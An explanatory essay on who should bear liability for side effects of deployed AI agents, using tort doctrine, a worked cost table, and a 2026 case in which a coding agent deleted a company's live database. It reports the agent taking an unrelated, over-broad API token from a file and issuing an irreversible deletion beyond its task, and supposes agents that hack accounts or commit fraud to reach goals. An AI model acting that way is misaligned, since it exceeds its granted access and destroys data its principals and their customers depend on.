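# Who should pay to prevent the side effects of deployed AI agents

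## Side effects, the parties who can prevent them, and the basic rules of accident law

An AI agent is software that runs on a large language model and acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a payment account. A person gives it a goal, and the agent works out and carries out the many steps needed to reach it. This makes agents worth paying for, but it also means an agent can do damage while pursuing a goal nobody would object to. Courts use tort law, the law of accidents and other wrongs, to decide whether the victim bears the loss or someone else must pay for it. The prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to spend money on prevention.

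A side effect is harm that an agent causes while pursuing its task and that the user did not ask for. The term comes from AI safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used it for failures in which a designer's objective covers one task and leaves out the rest of the environment. Its example was a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and so knocks over a vase in its path.

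The vase breaks as a by-product, but an agent can also do harm as a means to its goal. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. Both harms are side effects, because the user asked for neither. When a user instructs an agent to break into a competitor's network, however, the harm is the task. This is misuse, the use of a product in a way its maker did not intend, and it may reduce or end the maker's liability.

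The border is not always sharp. Someone who writes "get it done, I don't care how" neither asks for a break-in nor rules one out. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), the legal difficulty is that the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it.

### An agent clears a mailbox

Suppose a café owner subscribes to an office agent and tells it to clear her mailbox. One unread message is from her coffee roaster, asking her to confirm or cancel next week's order. The agent replies "cancel", which closes the thread. The café runs out of coffee, the roaster loses a sale, and the self-employed driver the roaster had booked for the delivery loses a day's work.

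The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent on it. In this example, one AI company did both. The deployer is the business that puts the agent to work, gives it tools and permissions, and offers it to customers or staff. In this case, the deployer is an office-software firm that connected the agent to its customers' mailboxes and allowed it to send messages. The café owner is the user, because she gave the agent its task. The driver is an outsider, because the agent harmed him and he has no contract with the developer, deployer or user. The roaster has a contract with the café owner, so he is not an outsider in this sense, but he never dealt with either of the technology companies.

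Real supply chains can be longer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds the cloud company that hosts the model to the list of those who might share responsibility. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that the agent itself is not a legal person and cannot own property or pay damages, so liability has to fall on a human being or a company. In California, Yao notes, a statute called AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy alone as a defence.

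Each party could have done something beforehand. A precaution is anything for which a party gives up money, time or performance to make harm less likely or smaller. The developer's main precaution is alignment effort, the training and testing that make a model less likely to cause side effects. It could train the model to treat a cancellation as consequential and to ask first. Amodei and colleagues argued that listing every possible "vase" in advance is not feasible, but that side effects are similar across very different tasks, so training against them in one setting may carry over to others. If so, one developer's effort protects every café at once. Such training is difficult, however, because an agent that simply loses reward for any change in its surroundings will also try to stop other people from changing things.

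The office-software firm could have let the agent read and archive mail but not send it. It could have required the owner's approval before the agent sent any message that committed her to something, and kept a log of what the agent did. Yao would include such confirmation steps and logs in the developer's duty of care, though in practice whichever company controls the interface can add them.

Users can choose an agent that suits the job, write better instructions and watch what it does. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) say these steps correspond to what courts already expect of someone who delegates work to a person. They add that anticipating every scenario in an instruction is impractical, and that the gaps leave room for side effects. The café owner would have had to think of the roaster's email before telling the agent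 to deal with her email, which would largely defeat the purpose of using an agent. The driver could do nothing useful, but some outsiders can do more, such as a company that keeps backups or secures its systems against intruders of every kind.

### Who acts, who bears the cost, who pays for the harm

Arguments about agents often fail to separate three questions: who takes the precaution, who bears its burden, and who pays for the harm that happens anyway. If the office-software firm adds an approval step, the firm takes the precaution, but the café owner bears much of the burden through a higher subscription and the time she spends approving emails. If she then approves a cancellation without reading it, a driver still loses work, and either someone compensates him or he bears the loss himself. A slogan such as "make the developers pay" does not make clear which of these the developers should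 do.

Liability determines only who pays for the harm that precautions don't prevent, so it influences precautions indirectly. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and it will try to recover the expense from its customers. If customers pay for accidents instead, the company has less reason to prevent them, unless customers can tell a careful agent from a careless one and will pay more for the careful one. For this reason economists often look for the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a given harm most cheaply. Gabison and Xian think this principle favours putting liability on the companies that provide agents, because users may be unable to spot a defect, or to fix one they do spot.

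Contracts can then shift the loss again. A developer may give a deployer an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses or legal liabilities, or the deployer's terms of service may leave the loss with the user. Gabison and Xian think such contracts make sense because providers cannot predict how customers will use their agents and do not want to carry a risk they cannot quantify. Following the economist Ronald Coase, they hold that the parties can best divide the risk by contract once legislators and courts have made clear who is initially liable. This works for the parties to those contracts, but the driver was not one of them.

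### Negligence

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and judges made much of it case by case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), it compensates victims, deters harmful conduct and sometimes punishes it. The most important tort for agents is negligence, which makes a party liable only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must establish a duty, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. British courts require much the same.

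Everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. Van der Merwe and colleagues stress that a company owes this duty to everybody its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. An AI developer therefore owes it to strangers as well as to its customers.

Breach means taking less than reasonable care. Courts treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of breach. For AI companies those norms are still forming, as Axios notes, which makes breach harder to prove.

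Causation has two parts. The first is that the harm would not have happened but for the breach. The plaintiff must show that the agent would not have sent the cancellation if there had been proper testing or a proper approval step. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, has argued that the opacity of AI models makes this link too hard to prove. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, answers that courts have often relaxed the requirement to prove causation where it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs, and that they tend to be lenient when the evidence of carelessness is strong. The case law supports him, but a plaintiff who must rely on a judge's leniency will probably settle for less.

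The connection must also be close enough, which usually means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury. This test is hard to apply to agents because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) concludes that a user often cannot foresee these decisions, apart from obvious steps such as writing and sending an email when told to send one. A developer can test the model many times before release, so it is better placed to know what sorts of things go wrong. Some scholars want courts to ask only whether alignment failures as a class were foreseeable. Yao accepts that this approach helps to establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not settle how to divide the blame between developer and user.

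Once courts have decided who is to blame, they can divide damages under comparative fault, where each party pays in proportion to its share of the blame. Courts also apply vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. People disagree about whether a business should be liable for a software agent in the same way.

A plaintiff who proves all this can recover compensatory damages, which aim to put the plaintiff back in the position they were in before the accident and may include money for pain and suffering. Courts add punitive damages only for especially bad conduct.

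### Strict liability and defective products

Under strict liability the defendant pays for the harm it causes, however much care it took. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off your hand and rubble from nearby blasting. Courts apply this rule only to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities and rarely add to the list.

Product liability, a maker's or seller's liability for harm that a defective product causes, is often described as strict too. The plaintiff has to prove a defect instead of carelessness. The standard American definitions, which Open Casebook's *Products Liability* reproduces, recognise three kinds:

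- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. Say the office agent's design included an approval step and a faulty update dropped it for some customers.
- A design defect exists where a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. In the café's case, nobody ever built the approval step.
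- A warning defect exists where reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them. Perhaps nobody told café owners that the agent could answer their suppliers.

Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that the doctrine for design and warnings has drifted towards negligence, because asking whether a better design was reasonable is close to asking whether the designer acted reasonably. Most side effects will raise questions of design, because every copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers that training produces). An agent that cancels a coffee order is therefore usually working as its developer built it, and there is no better copy to compare it with.

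It is also unclear whether American courts will treat an AI model as a product. A federal trial court has treated a chatbot as one, but Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Product liability also covers only what a company sells or distributes, so it does not apply when a developer runs an agent inside its own offices. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

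### Losses that are only financial

Even if the driver sues and proves that the developer was careless, he will probably lose. Courts compensate people for injury and property damage far more readily than for lost income alone. If the agent's carelessly built controls had damaged his van, he could claim for the repair and for the work he missed while it was off the road. A day's pay lost without any injury or property damage is a purely economic loss, which people usually can't recover in negligence, as Cuéllar (2019) confirmed for California's Supreme Court in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*. The main exception is for a "special relationship". For example, an heir who loses an inheritance because a notary botched the will can sue the notary, since the notary's work was meant to benefit her.

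The American Law Institute's *Cal. Supreme Court Cites Restatement 3d Torts* (2019) quotes two practical reasons for the rule from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. Financial losses spread from one business to the next without any natural stopping point, and unlimited claims could push a company to abandon a useful activity. A trial judge in the same litigation had accepted the opposing argument that companies will spend too little on preventing accidents if they do not face the full cost of them.

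The rule matters more for agents than for cars because agents work with orders, accounts and messages, so the harm they cause is often financial. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that is given the innocent task of keeping a user's online business profitable and does it by defrauding someone. Under existing negligence doctrine, the victim has no claim against even a careless developer. He calls this a "remedial black hole" and proposes a narrow fix: developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. He thinks a general duty to avoid causing financial loss would be much too broad. His proposal would help the fraud victim but not the driver, since cancelling an order is neither a crime nor a fraud.

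### Harm to users and harm to outsiders

The café owner chose the agent. She could have bought a more cautious one or kept reading her own email, and she benefits from the time it saves. If its mistakes harm her too much, she can cancel her subscription, so the companies have some reason to protect her even without a lawsuit. Her contract with the deployer can also set in advance who bears which losses, and the deployer may offer her a lower price for taking on more of the risk. Yao recounts a press report of a man who also chose to use an agent. He asked it to find him a speaking slot at Davos and let it negotiate while he slept, and he woke to find that it had agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs.

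This choice is limited, since few café owners can judge how a model will behave, and an employee may have to use whatever agent the employer provides. But an outsider has no choice. He pays no subscription that he could withdraw, and he had no chance to bargain over the risk. Amodei and colleagues described avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the economists' term for costs that fall on people outside a transaction. Sometimes the user even gains from the harm, as the online business does from the fraud, and then customer pressure discourages the developer from preventing it. Ramakrishnan expects many developers to favour users over third parties when their interests conflict, for ordinary commercial reasons.

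The choice of legal rule also matters for bystanders. They can sue over defective products, but product liability developed around consumers, and one of its tests for defective design is based on what a consumer would expect of the product. A driver who has never heard of the office agent has no such expectations. Negligence covers everyone foreseeably at risk, which is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers it as the foundation of AI liability. But it too would need a wider duty of care to cover a loss like the driver's.

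## How each liability rule changes spending on prevention: a worked example

Preventing an accident can cost more than the accident would. Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, built his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents* on this observation. He thought the main function of accident law was to minimize the total of the harm accidents do and the money people spend to avoid them. According to Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, the only economic question about accidents before Calabresi and Coase was how best to compensate the victims. They pointed out that liability also changes how people behave beforehand. By Calabresi's standard, a developer can spend too much on alignment effort as well as too little.

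In this invented example, a property manager, the user, has an agent run the heating and water in an office building and tells it to cut the energy bill. A building-software firm, the deployer, supplies the agent, and an AI company, the developer, trained the model. One freezing weekend the agent turns the heating off. The pipes burst, and the water ruins the stock of the shop next door. The shopkeeper, an outsider, has lost property and not just income, so the rule against claims for purely economic loss doesn't bar her claim.

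Without any precautions, such a flood has a 2% chance of happening in a given year and costs the shopkeeper $100,000. The expected harm, meaning the average over many such buildings, is therefore $2,000 per building and year. Each of the three parties can reduce it:

- The developer can train the model to avoid drastic actions. This costs $500 per building and year and multiplies the risk by 0.4.
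- The deployer can limit the agent's permissions, for instance with a minimum temperature that the agent cannot override. This costs $350 and multiplies the risk by 0.5.
- The user can have a caretaker review the agent's changes. This costs $1,600 and multiplies the risk by 0.25.

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of a flood | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
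| Nobody | $0 | 2% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Developer | $500 | 0.8% | $800 | $1,300 |
| Deployer | $350 | 1% | $1,000 | $1,350 |
| User | $1,600 | 0.5% | $500 | $2,100 |
| Developer and deployer | $850 | 0.4% | $400 | $1,250 |
| Developer and user | $2,100 | 0.2% | $200 | $2,300 |
| Deployer and user | $1,950 | 0.25% | $250 | $2,200 |
| All three | $2,450 | 0.1% | $100 | $2,550 |

The total is lowest, at $1,250, when the developer and the deployer both act, though four buildings in a thousand still flood a shop each year. Adding the caretaker's review would be the safest combination but also the most expensive, because the review would cost $1,600 and prevent only another $300 of harm. On Calabresi's view, society should therefore accept the remaining floods.

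Whether a deployer should limit an agent's permissions depends on how well the model already behaves, because the two precautions overlap. Permission limits prevent $1,000 of harm if the developer has done nothing, but only $400 if the developer has trained the model. If training reduced the risk to 30% of its original level instead of 40%, the limits would prevent only $300 of harm and would no longer be worth their $350 cost.

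### Finding the least-cost avoider

Judges won't have a table like this one. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and his fellow law professor Jon Hirschoff proposed a test that doesn't require one. The court would decide only which party is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. That party would then pay for the harm. Calabresi and Hirschoff accept that when one party knows more and another can do more, the court must weigh one advantage against the other.

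In the building example, the test rules out the property manager. Even if nobody else took precautions, a caretaker's review would cost more than the $1,500 of harm it would prevent. Choosing between the developer and the deployer is harder. The deployer's precaution is cheaper, but the total cost is $50 lower if the developer acts. The developer sees how its model behaves across thousands of deployments, while the deployer knows that this agent controls water pipes. A judge could reasonably pick either company, and picking the wrong one would cost only $50, compared with at least $650 for wrongly picking the property manager.

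Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that the test for a single least-cost avoider assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, so only the one with the cheaper precaution should act. That assumption can fail for agents, as it does in the building, where each precaution leaves some of the risk in place and two companies should act. Calling the developer the least-cost avoider lowers the total to $1,300, but it gives the deployer no reason to take its own precaution.

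Some critics doubt that courts can identify the cheaper avoider. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises Rizzo's argument that technology changes too quickly and that nobody can measure social cost objectively. He concludes that strict liability is preferable because it spares courts such questions. This is persuasive when there is one possible defendant. With a developer, a deployer and a user, somebody still has to decide which of them is strictly liable, which again raises the question of who can avoid the harm most cheaply.

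### Bargaining over precautions

Coase argued that if people could bargain without cost, they would arrange the cheapest form of prevention regardless of who was liable. In Shavell's example, a factory's smoke does $1,000 of damage to a neighbour, and a $100 smoke scrubber would prevent it. If the factory is liable, it installs the scrubber. If it isn't, the neighbour can pay it between $100 and $1,000 to install one. The scrubber is installed in both cases, and the law determines only who pays.

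The shopkeeper, like any outsider, has no practical way to do this. For this reason, Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, assumes that strangers make no such contracts and that the liability rule therefore determines how much care people take.

The developer and the deployer have a contract with each other. Suppose the law makes the developer pay for every flood. After training the model, the developer still has $800 of expected liability. Permission limits would halve that, so the developer would pay the deployer up to $400 to adopt them, and they cost the deployer $350. Adopting them brings the total cost down to its minimum of $1,250. The deal is worth only $50 per building, so the companies will make it only if negotiating and checking cost less than that. The developer could save on negotiation by making permission limits a condition of using its model.

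Bargaining in the other direction is harder. A deployer liable for every flood would pay $500 for training that saves it $600. But a developer trains a model once for all its customers, and the $500 is only one building's share of the total cost. A deployer cannot buy only its share of the training, and each deployer would rather let the others pay.

### Strict liability for one party

Shavell's model puts the comparison of rules in general terms. Let *x* be the amount a party spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm. Calabresi's goal is to minimise

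*x + p(x)h*.

The best level of care is the point at which spending one more dollar would reduce expected harm by one dollar. Under strict liability, the party pays for both its own care and all the harm, so it minimizes its own costs by choosing this level. The court only has to measure the harm and doesn't need to know anything about precautions.

If the developer alone is strictly liable for the floods, it trains the model, because it would bear $1,300 with training and $2,000 without it. The total cost is then $1,300, or $1,250 if the developer can pay or require deployers to set permission limits. If the deployer alone is liable, it sets the limits, the developer does nothing, and the total cost is $1,350.

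If the user alone is liable, the manager expects to pay $2,000 in damages without a caretaker's review, or $2,100 in total with one, so he skips the review and pays for the floods. The shopkeeper gets compensation, but the building is as dangerous as it would be if nobody were liable.

Liable users could still pressure the companies by choosing safer agents. Shavell's 1980 article calls the price of a product plus the losses the buyer expects to bear its "full price". An agent with both companies' precautions costs the manager $850 more to buy and exposes him to $400 of liability, while an agent without them exposes him to $2,000. If managers can see the difference, they buy from the careful companies, and the total falls to $1,250 even though only users are liable.

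If managers know only the average risk of all agents, no company gains by being more careful than the rest. Making users liable could therefore work for large firms that test agents before buying them, but probably not for small ones.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Under negligence, a court has to decide how much care was enough. The best-known method comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case recounted in *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules* (Feldman and Frost, 1998). A tug's crew adjusted a barge's mooring lines badly while nobody was on board the barge. The barge drifted off, hit a tanker and sank. Judge Learned Hand held that a party is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, times the loss, L. He applied this test to the barge's owner, who was also a victim of the accident. Keeping an attendant on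 board would have cost less than the expected loss, so the owner shared the blame.

If a judge took B < PL literally, however, the property manager would be negligent too. The review costs $1,600 and the expected harm without precautions is $2,000. But the review would remove only $1,500 of that harm. The correct comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the *reduction* in expected harm that it brings, given what everyone else should be doing. Economists call this the marginal form of the test. In the building it gives these results:

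- Training costs $500 and prevents $600 of harm if the deployer has set limits, so the developer should do it.
- Permission limits cost $350 and prevent $400 of harm if the developer has trained the model, so the deployer should set them.
- Review costs $1,600 and prevents $300 of harm once the companies have done their part, so the user need not bother.

If the court sets the standard this way, both companies will meet it. The deployer spends $350 on limits and owes nothing. If it skipped them, it would be the only careless party and would face the full $800 of expected harm that remains after training. Even if the court made it pay only for the floods that limits would have prevented, it would expect to pay $400, which is still more than $350. The same reasoning applies to the developer. The total is $1,250, the minimum, and the companies don't need to negotiate with each other. The shopkeepers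 bear the remaining $400 of expected harm, because neither company has been careless when a flood does happen.

All this depends on the court setting the right standard, and to do that it must know what each precaution costs and how well it works. As Calabresi and Hirschoff note, Hand himself warned that his variables are practically impossible to quantify. Shavell shows that if courts make mistakes when they measure care, companies tend to take more than the ideal level of care to avoid being found negligent. If the standard is too low, companies can take too little care without being held liable.

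A court can also apply the formula correctly to the wrong party. In one of Feldman and Frost's examples, an accident has an expected cost of $100. The defendant could prevent it for $30 and the victim for $25. A court that looks only at the defendant finds him negligent because $30 is less than $100, so he takes the precaution even though the victim could have taken it for less. Likewise, a judge hearing a case against only the developer could demand training when a setting in the deployer's software would have prevented the harm for less.

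Calabresi called the negligence system "absurd". Posner, a judge and one of his main critics, replied that Calabresi offered nothing to replace it and had not looked at how it worked in practice. Posner cites studies that found that liability for fault reduces accidents, including car accidents.

### Splitting the damages

If the developer and the deployer each pay half of the damages regardless of fault, only one of them has reason to spend on prevention. If the deployer has already set permission limits, training the model would prevent another $600 of harm, but the developer would save only $300, which doesn't justify spending $500. If the developer has already trained the model, permission limits would save the deployer $200, which doesn't justify spending $350. The total is therefore $1,300 or $1,350, the same as if only one of them were liable.

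Changing the proportions doesn't help. For both to act, the developer would have to bear at least 83% of the damages and the deployer at least 88%, which adds up to 171%. Shavell shows that this problem is general, because under strict liability each party must face the full harm to have the right incentive, and a fixed split gives each of them less. If the two companies act together, they can solve it by contract, since their joint bill is lowest at $1,250.

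Comparative fault and a fixed split both divide the damages, but under comparative fault a careful company owes nothing, and if only one company was careless, it pays for everything. Each company therefore faces much the same threat as under ordinary negligence. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law that takes this approach to discrimination claims, dividing liability between the developers and deployers of automated decision systems according to their relative fault.

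But juries set the percentages, and they may consider more than fault. The same paper cites research by Best and Donohue on states where victims recover nothing if they bear most of the blame. Juries there were less likely to put a victim's share above 50% than juries in states without such a cut-off. Juries may be adjusting the percentages to get the result they want, in which case a company can't be sure that extra care will reduce its share.

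### When the liable party cannot pay

So far every party has been able to pay what it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied what happens when potential damages exceed a party's assets and insurance. Suppose the building-software firm is solely and strictly liable, but is a start-up that can pay at most $30,000 per flood. It expects to pay $600 a year in damages without permission limits and $300 with them. The limits would save the firm $300 but cost $350, so it doesn't buy them. The total goes back up to $2,000, and a flooded shopkeeper receives less than a third of her loss.

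Negligence works somewhat better here. The start-up expects to pay $600 if it is careless and nothing if it is careful, so it will spend the $350. This advantage disappears if the court doesn't hold the start-up liable for floods that the limits would not have prevented, because a careless start-up then expects to pay only $300, which is less than the $350. Neither rule will do much to make a firm with even less money spend on prevention.

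One remedy is to make a richer party liable as well, provided it has some control over the poorer one. Shavell's survey gives this as a main reason for vicarious liability, including the liability of lenders and others who can refuse their services. A developer can similarly deny its model to deployers that don't set permission limits.

Another remedy is a tax equal to the expected harm. The start-up can't pay $100,000 after a flood, but it can pay a tax of $2,000 a year without limits or $1,000 with them, and the $1,000 saving is easily enough to make the limits worthwhile. However, the government would have to estimate the risk, which for a new kind of agent is no easier than what courts must do under a negligence rule. Legislators can also make insurance compulsory, but according to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), this improves care only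 if insurers can observe how much care the insured takes.

Rich companies also spend too little on prevention if victims often fail to sue or can't tell what caused their loss. If the developer is strictly liable but shopkeepers trace the flood to the agent in only 40% of cases, training saves the developer $480 and costs $500, so the developer stops paying for it. Courts could restore the incentive by awarding two and a half times the harm in the cases that succeed. Shavell thinks damages should exceed the harm mainly when injurers can escape liability in this way, which may be common with agents because their actions can be hard to reconstruct afterwards.

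### Arguments for strict liability: more use and hidden care

If both rules can lead the companies to take the right precautions, the case for strict liability needs another basis. One argument concerns how much people do an activity, rather than how carefully they do it. *Sharing Residual Liability* notes that driving 10,000 miles a year makes an accident roughly ten times as likely as driving 1,000. Courts consider whether a driver was careful, but almost never whether the trip was worth making.

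In 1980 Shavell used taxis to show how liability rules affect businesses. Under negligence, careful taxi drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit. Competition keeps fares down to the cost of driving, so passengers take too many rides and there are too many accidents. Under strict liability, the fare also includes the expected cost of accidents, so people take a taxi only if the ride is worth the higher fare to them.

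The same thing happens with the heating agent. Say it saves the manager $1,100 a year after ordinary costs. Under negligence, the companies pass on the $850 they spend on precautions, so the manager still gains $250 and uses the agent. But the agent also causes $400 of expected harm to neighbours, so society loses $150. Under strict liability, the manager would pay for both the precautions and the harm, $1,250 in total, and would do without the agent. This argument gets stronger as agents spread, because a copy of an agent costs little to run and each copy adds risk, however careful its developer was.

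Current law does the opposite, because American courts generally reserve strict liability for dangerous activities that are also uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that requiring the activity to be uncommon is a mistake. For agents, this requirement would make strict liability harder to obtain as they became more common and the total harm grew.

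The other argument is that strict liability encourages care that a court cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court cannot make this part of the standard of care, so a negligence rule gives drivers no reason to check the mirror. Strict liability does, because drivers pay for accidents whatever a court can prove about their habits.

Much alignment effort is hard for a court to assess. A court can easily check whether the deployer set a minimum temperature, but it would have far more trouble telling whether the developer made a serious attempt to train the model against drastic actions, or what a better attempt would have achieved. If the court can't include training in the standard, the developer skips it, the deployer sets its limits and the total is $1,350. Strict liability for the developer would bring the total down to $1,300 or $1,250.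 The gain is small because permission limits are a good substitute for training in this building. If training multiplied the risk by 0.1, the developer acting alone would bring the total down to $700, and failing to reward that training would cost $650 per building.

How much of a developer's alignment effort stays hidden depends partly on the rules of evidence. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders still have few ways to observe agents. Yao wants to keep liability based on fault. He accepts that strict liability compensates victims better where evidence is truly unavailable, but adds that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logs. If courts counted missing logs against the company, it would have a reason to keep them. Courts could then learn more about what an agent did, but much less about how hard the developer had tried to align it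 during training.

### Arguments against strict liability: victims, users and lost benefits

Strict liability weakens the incentive to take precautions for everyone who isn't liable. Suppose the shopkeeper could spend $20 a year on raising her stock off the floor, to reduce her loss in a flood from $100,000 to $90,000. With both companies' precautions in place, this would save $40 a year on average, so it is worth doing. Under negligence she does it, because she bears the losses that careful companies cause. Under strict liability she has no reason to do it if she knows that somebody will compensate her in full.

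Courts can deal with this by refusing or reducing compensation for victims who were careless themselves. This defence restores the victim's incentive to take care, but not the incentive to avoid the danger. In Shavell's version, pedestrians who know that drivers will compensate them cross the road carefully but walk too many miles. He proved that no liability rule that depends only on the parties' care and the harm can lead both parties to choose the right levels of care and activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss, and they can't both do so. Strict liability is therefore better where the injurer's level of activity matters more, and negligence where the victim's does. The neighbours of a building with a heating agent have little activity to reduce, while a company that connects its systems to other people's agents has more choice about how much it does so.

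Users are a more serious problem. In Shavell's example of a power mower, if the maker pays for all accidents, the mower's price covers the average risk, but the owner has no reason to mow less often. A manager with a flat subscription is in the same position if he has the agent adjust the heating every five minutes or gives it reckless instructions. This does not worsen the total in the worked example, because the user's precaution is too expensive anyway. If a useful review cost less than $300, it would be worth adding to what the companies do, but users would have no reason to do it under a rule that made only the developer liable, unless the developer could require it by contract or charge careless users more.

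The last objection is that strict liability can discourage useful activities, because companies pay for the harm they do to strangers but aren't paid for the benefits strangers receive. Shavell's model counts only the benefits that go to the injurer or its customers. Suppose the heating agent saves the manager $1,100 and also reduces peak demand on the power grid, which is worth $300 to other people. The total benefit is $1,400, more than the $1,250 that the agent costs society. The manager would keep the agent under negligence, but under strict liability he still gives it up, because its $1,250 price is more than the $1,100 he saves.

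This objection is sound, but it concerns how many agents people use, not how safe each one is. The developer has the same reason to train its model whether or not the power grid benefits. A negligence rule corrects for the missing benefits only by accident, since the harm it leaves with neighbours is unrelated to the good an agent does for the grid. A subsidy for such benefits would be more accurate, if the government could measure them.

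The cost of running the legal system could outweigh most of these differences. Shavell's survey cites estimates that legal expenses and the time of everyone involved amount to a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives. Strict liability leads to more claims, but claims under negligence are more complicated, so he finds no clear general reason to think either rule is cheaper. But if the developer had to compensate every flooded shopkeeper, paying out the remaining $400 of expected harm would cost about another $400, which is eight times what society gains in this example from having the deployer act as well as the developer.

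## A coding agent deletes a company's database: who could have prevented it most cheaply?

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, which use it to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent doing routine work for the company deleted its live database. Anthropic had trained the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cursor had built the coding agent that ran on it. PocketOS gave the agent its task and its access, so it was both the user and the deployer. A fourth company, Railway, hosted the database in its cloud but had no part in making or using the agent.

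### The incident

Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. According to Crane, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the software that engineers use for tests. A login there didn't work, and the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It needed an API token, a digital key that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway one command, and within nine seconds the volume, which held the live data, was gone.

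Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too. The latest copy Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old copy and spent the day helping its customers reconstruct the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway still had the newer data in its offsite disaster backups, and it restored the database within half an hour after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, which it calls the day after the incident. But Crane's post and the AI Incident Database both date the deletion to Friday, so PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days. Press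 reports mention 30 hours, which is how much time had passed when Crane wrote his post.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab on Railway's blog, confirms that the agent found a token on the customer's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately. Only Crane's account supports the claims about the agent's instructions and the rental firms' losses. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence because, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains, models generate such text from patterns in their training data and from the conversation, and they tend to please the user.

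Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. Cooper blamed both a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything and an old part of the API that lacked Railway's usual safeguard. After the recovery, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) still reported no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### Railway: delayed deletion and narrower keys

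If a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could undo the deletion. The API had no such delay. By the following week, Abdelwahab had reported that Railway had added the delay to the API and now delayed the deletion of backups as well.

This was probably the cheapest precaution open to anyone. Railway had already built the feature and only had to extend it, which took days. Keeping a deleted volume for two more days costs about a fifteenth of a month's storage. One small drawback is that some customers may want sensitive data gone immediately. The change protects every Railway customer, whichever agent they use, and also covers data that customers delete by mistake themselves.

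Railway had reason to expect the problem. Some weeks before the incident, in a support forum thread titled *ACCIDENTAL CLI DELETION*, a customer reported deleting a live project by typed command and losing business by the minute. The reply was that such deletions skip the trash and are permanent. Cooper's first response to Crane was that a deletion like his should not be possible, so reports of the problem may not have reached Railway's leadership. Cooper later said the improvements were already in development. A court applying the Hand formula would readily find that Railway should have taken this precaution, since the burden was a few days' work and the possible loss was a customer's whole business.

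Narrower tokens are a less straightforward fix. Crane complains that every Railway token can do everything and that customers had asked for limited ones for years. Abdelwahab answers that Railway did offer tokens tied to a single project, but that its website made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Both may be right, since a project token limits which project a key works on, while Crane wanted to limit which commands it can run. Web domains usually belong to the live service, so a token for that one project might still have been able to delete its database. Limiting tokens by type of command would have stopped the agent, but Railway would have to assign every command to a permission, and customers would have to choose the right permissions.

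### PocketOS: keys and backups

PocketOS could have kept the token off the machine where the agent worked. This takes minutes, but somebody has to think of it, and Crane says nothing warned him how powerful the token was.

The company could also have copied its data to another provider every night, which would have cut the gap in its records from three months to a day. For a small database, this probably takes a few hours to set up and costs little afterwards. It also protects against hackers, faulty updates and host failures, so it would be worth having even if agents never made mistakes.

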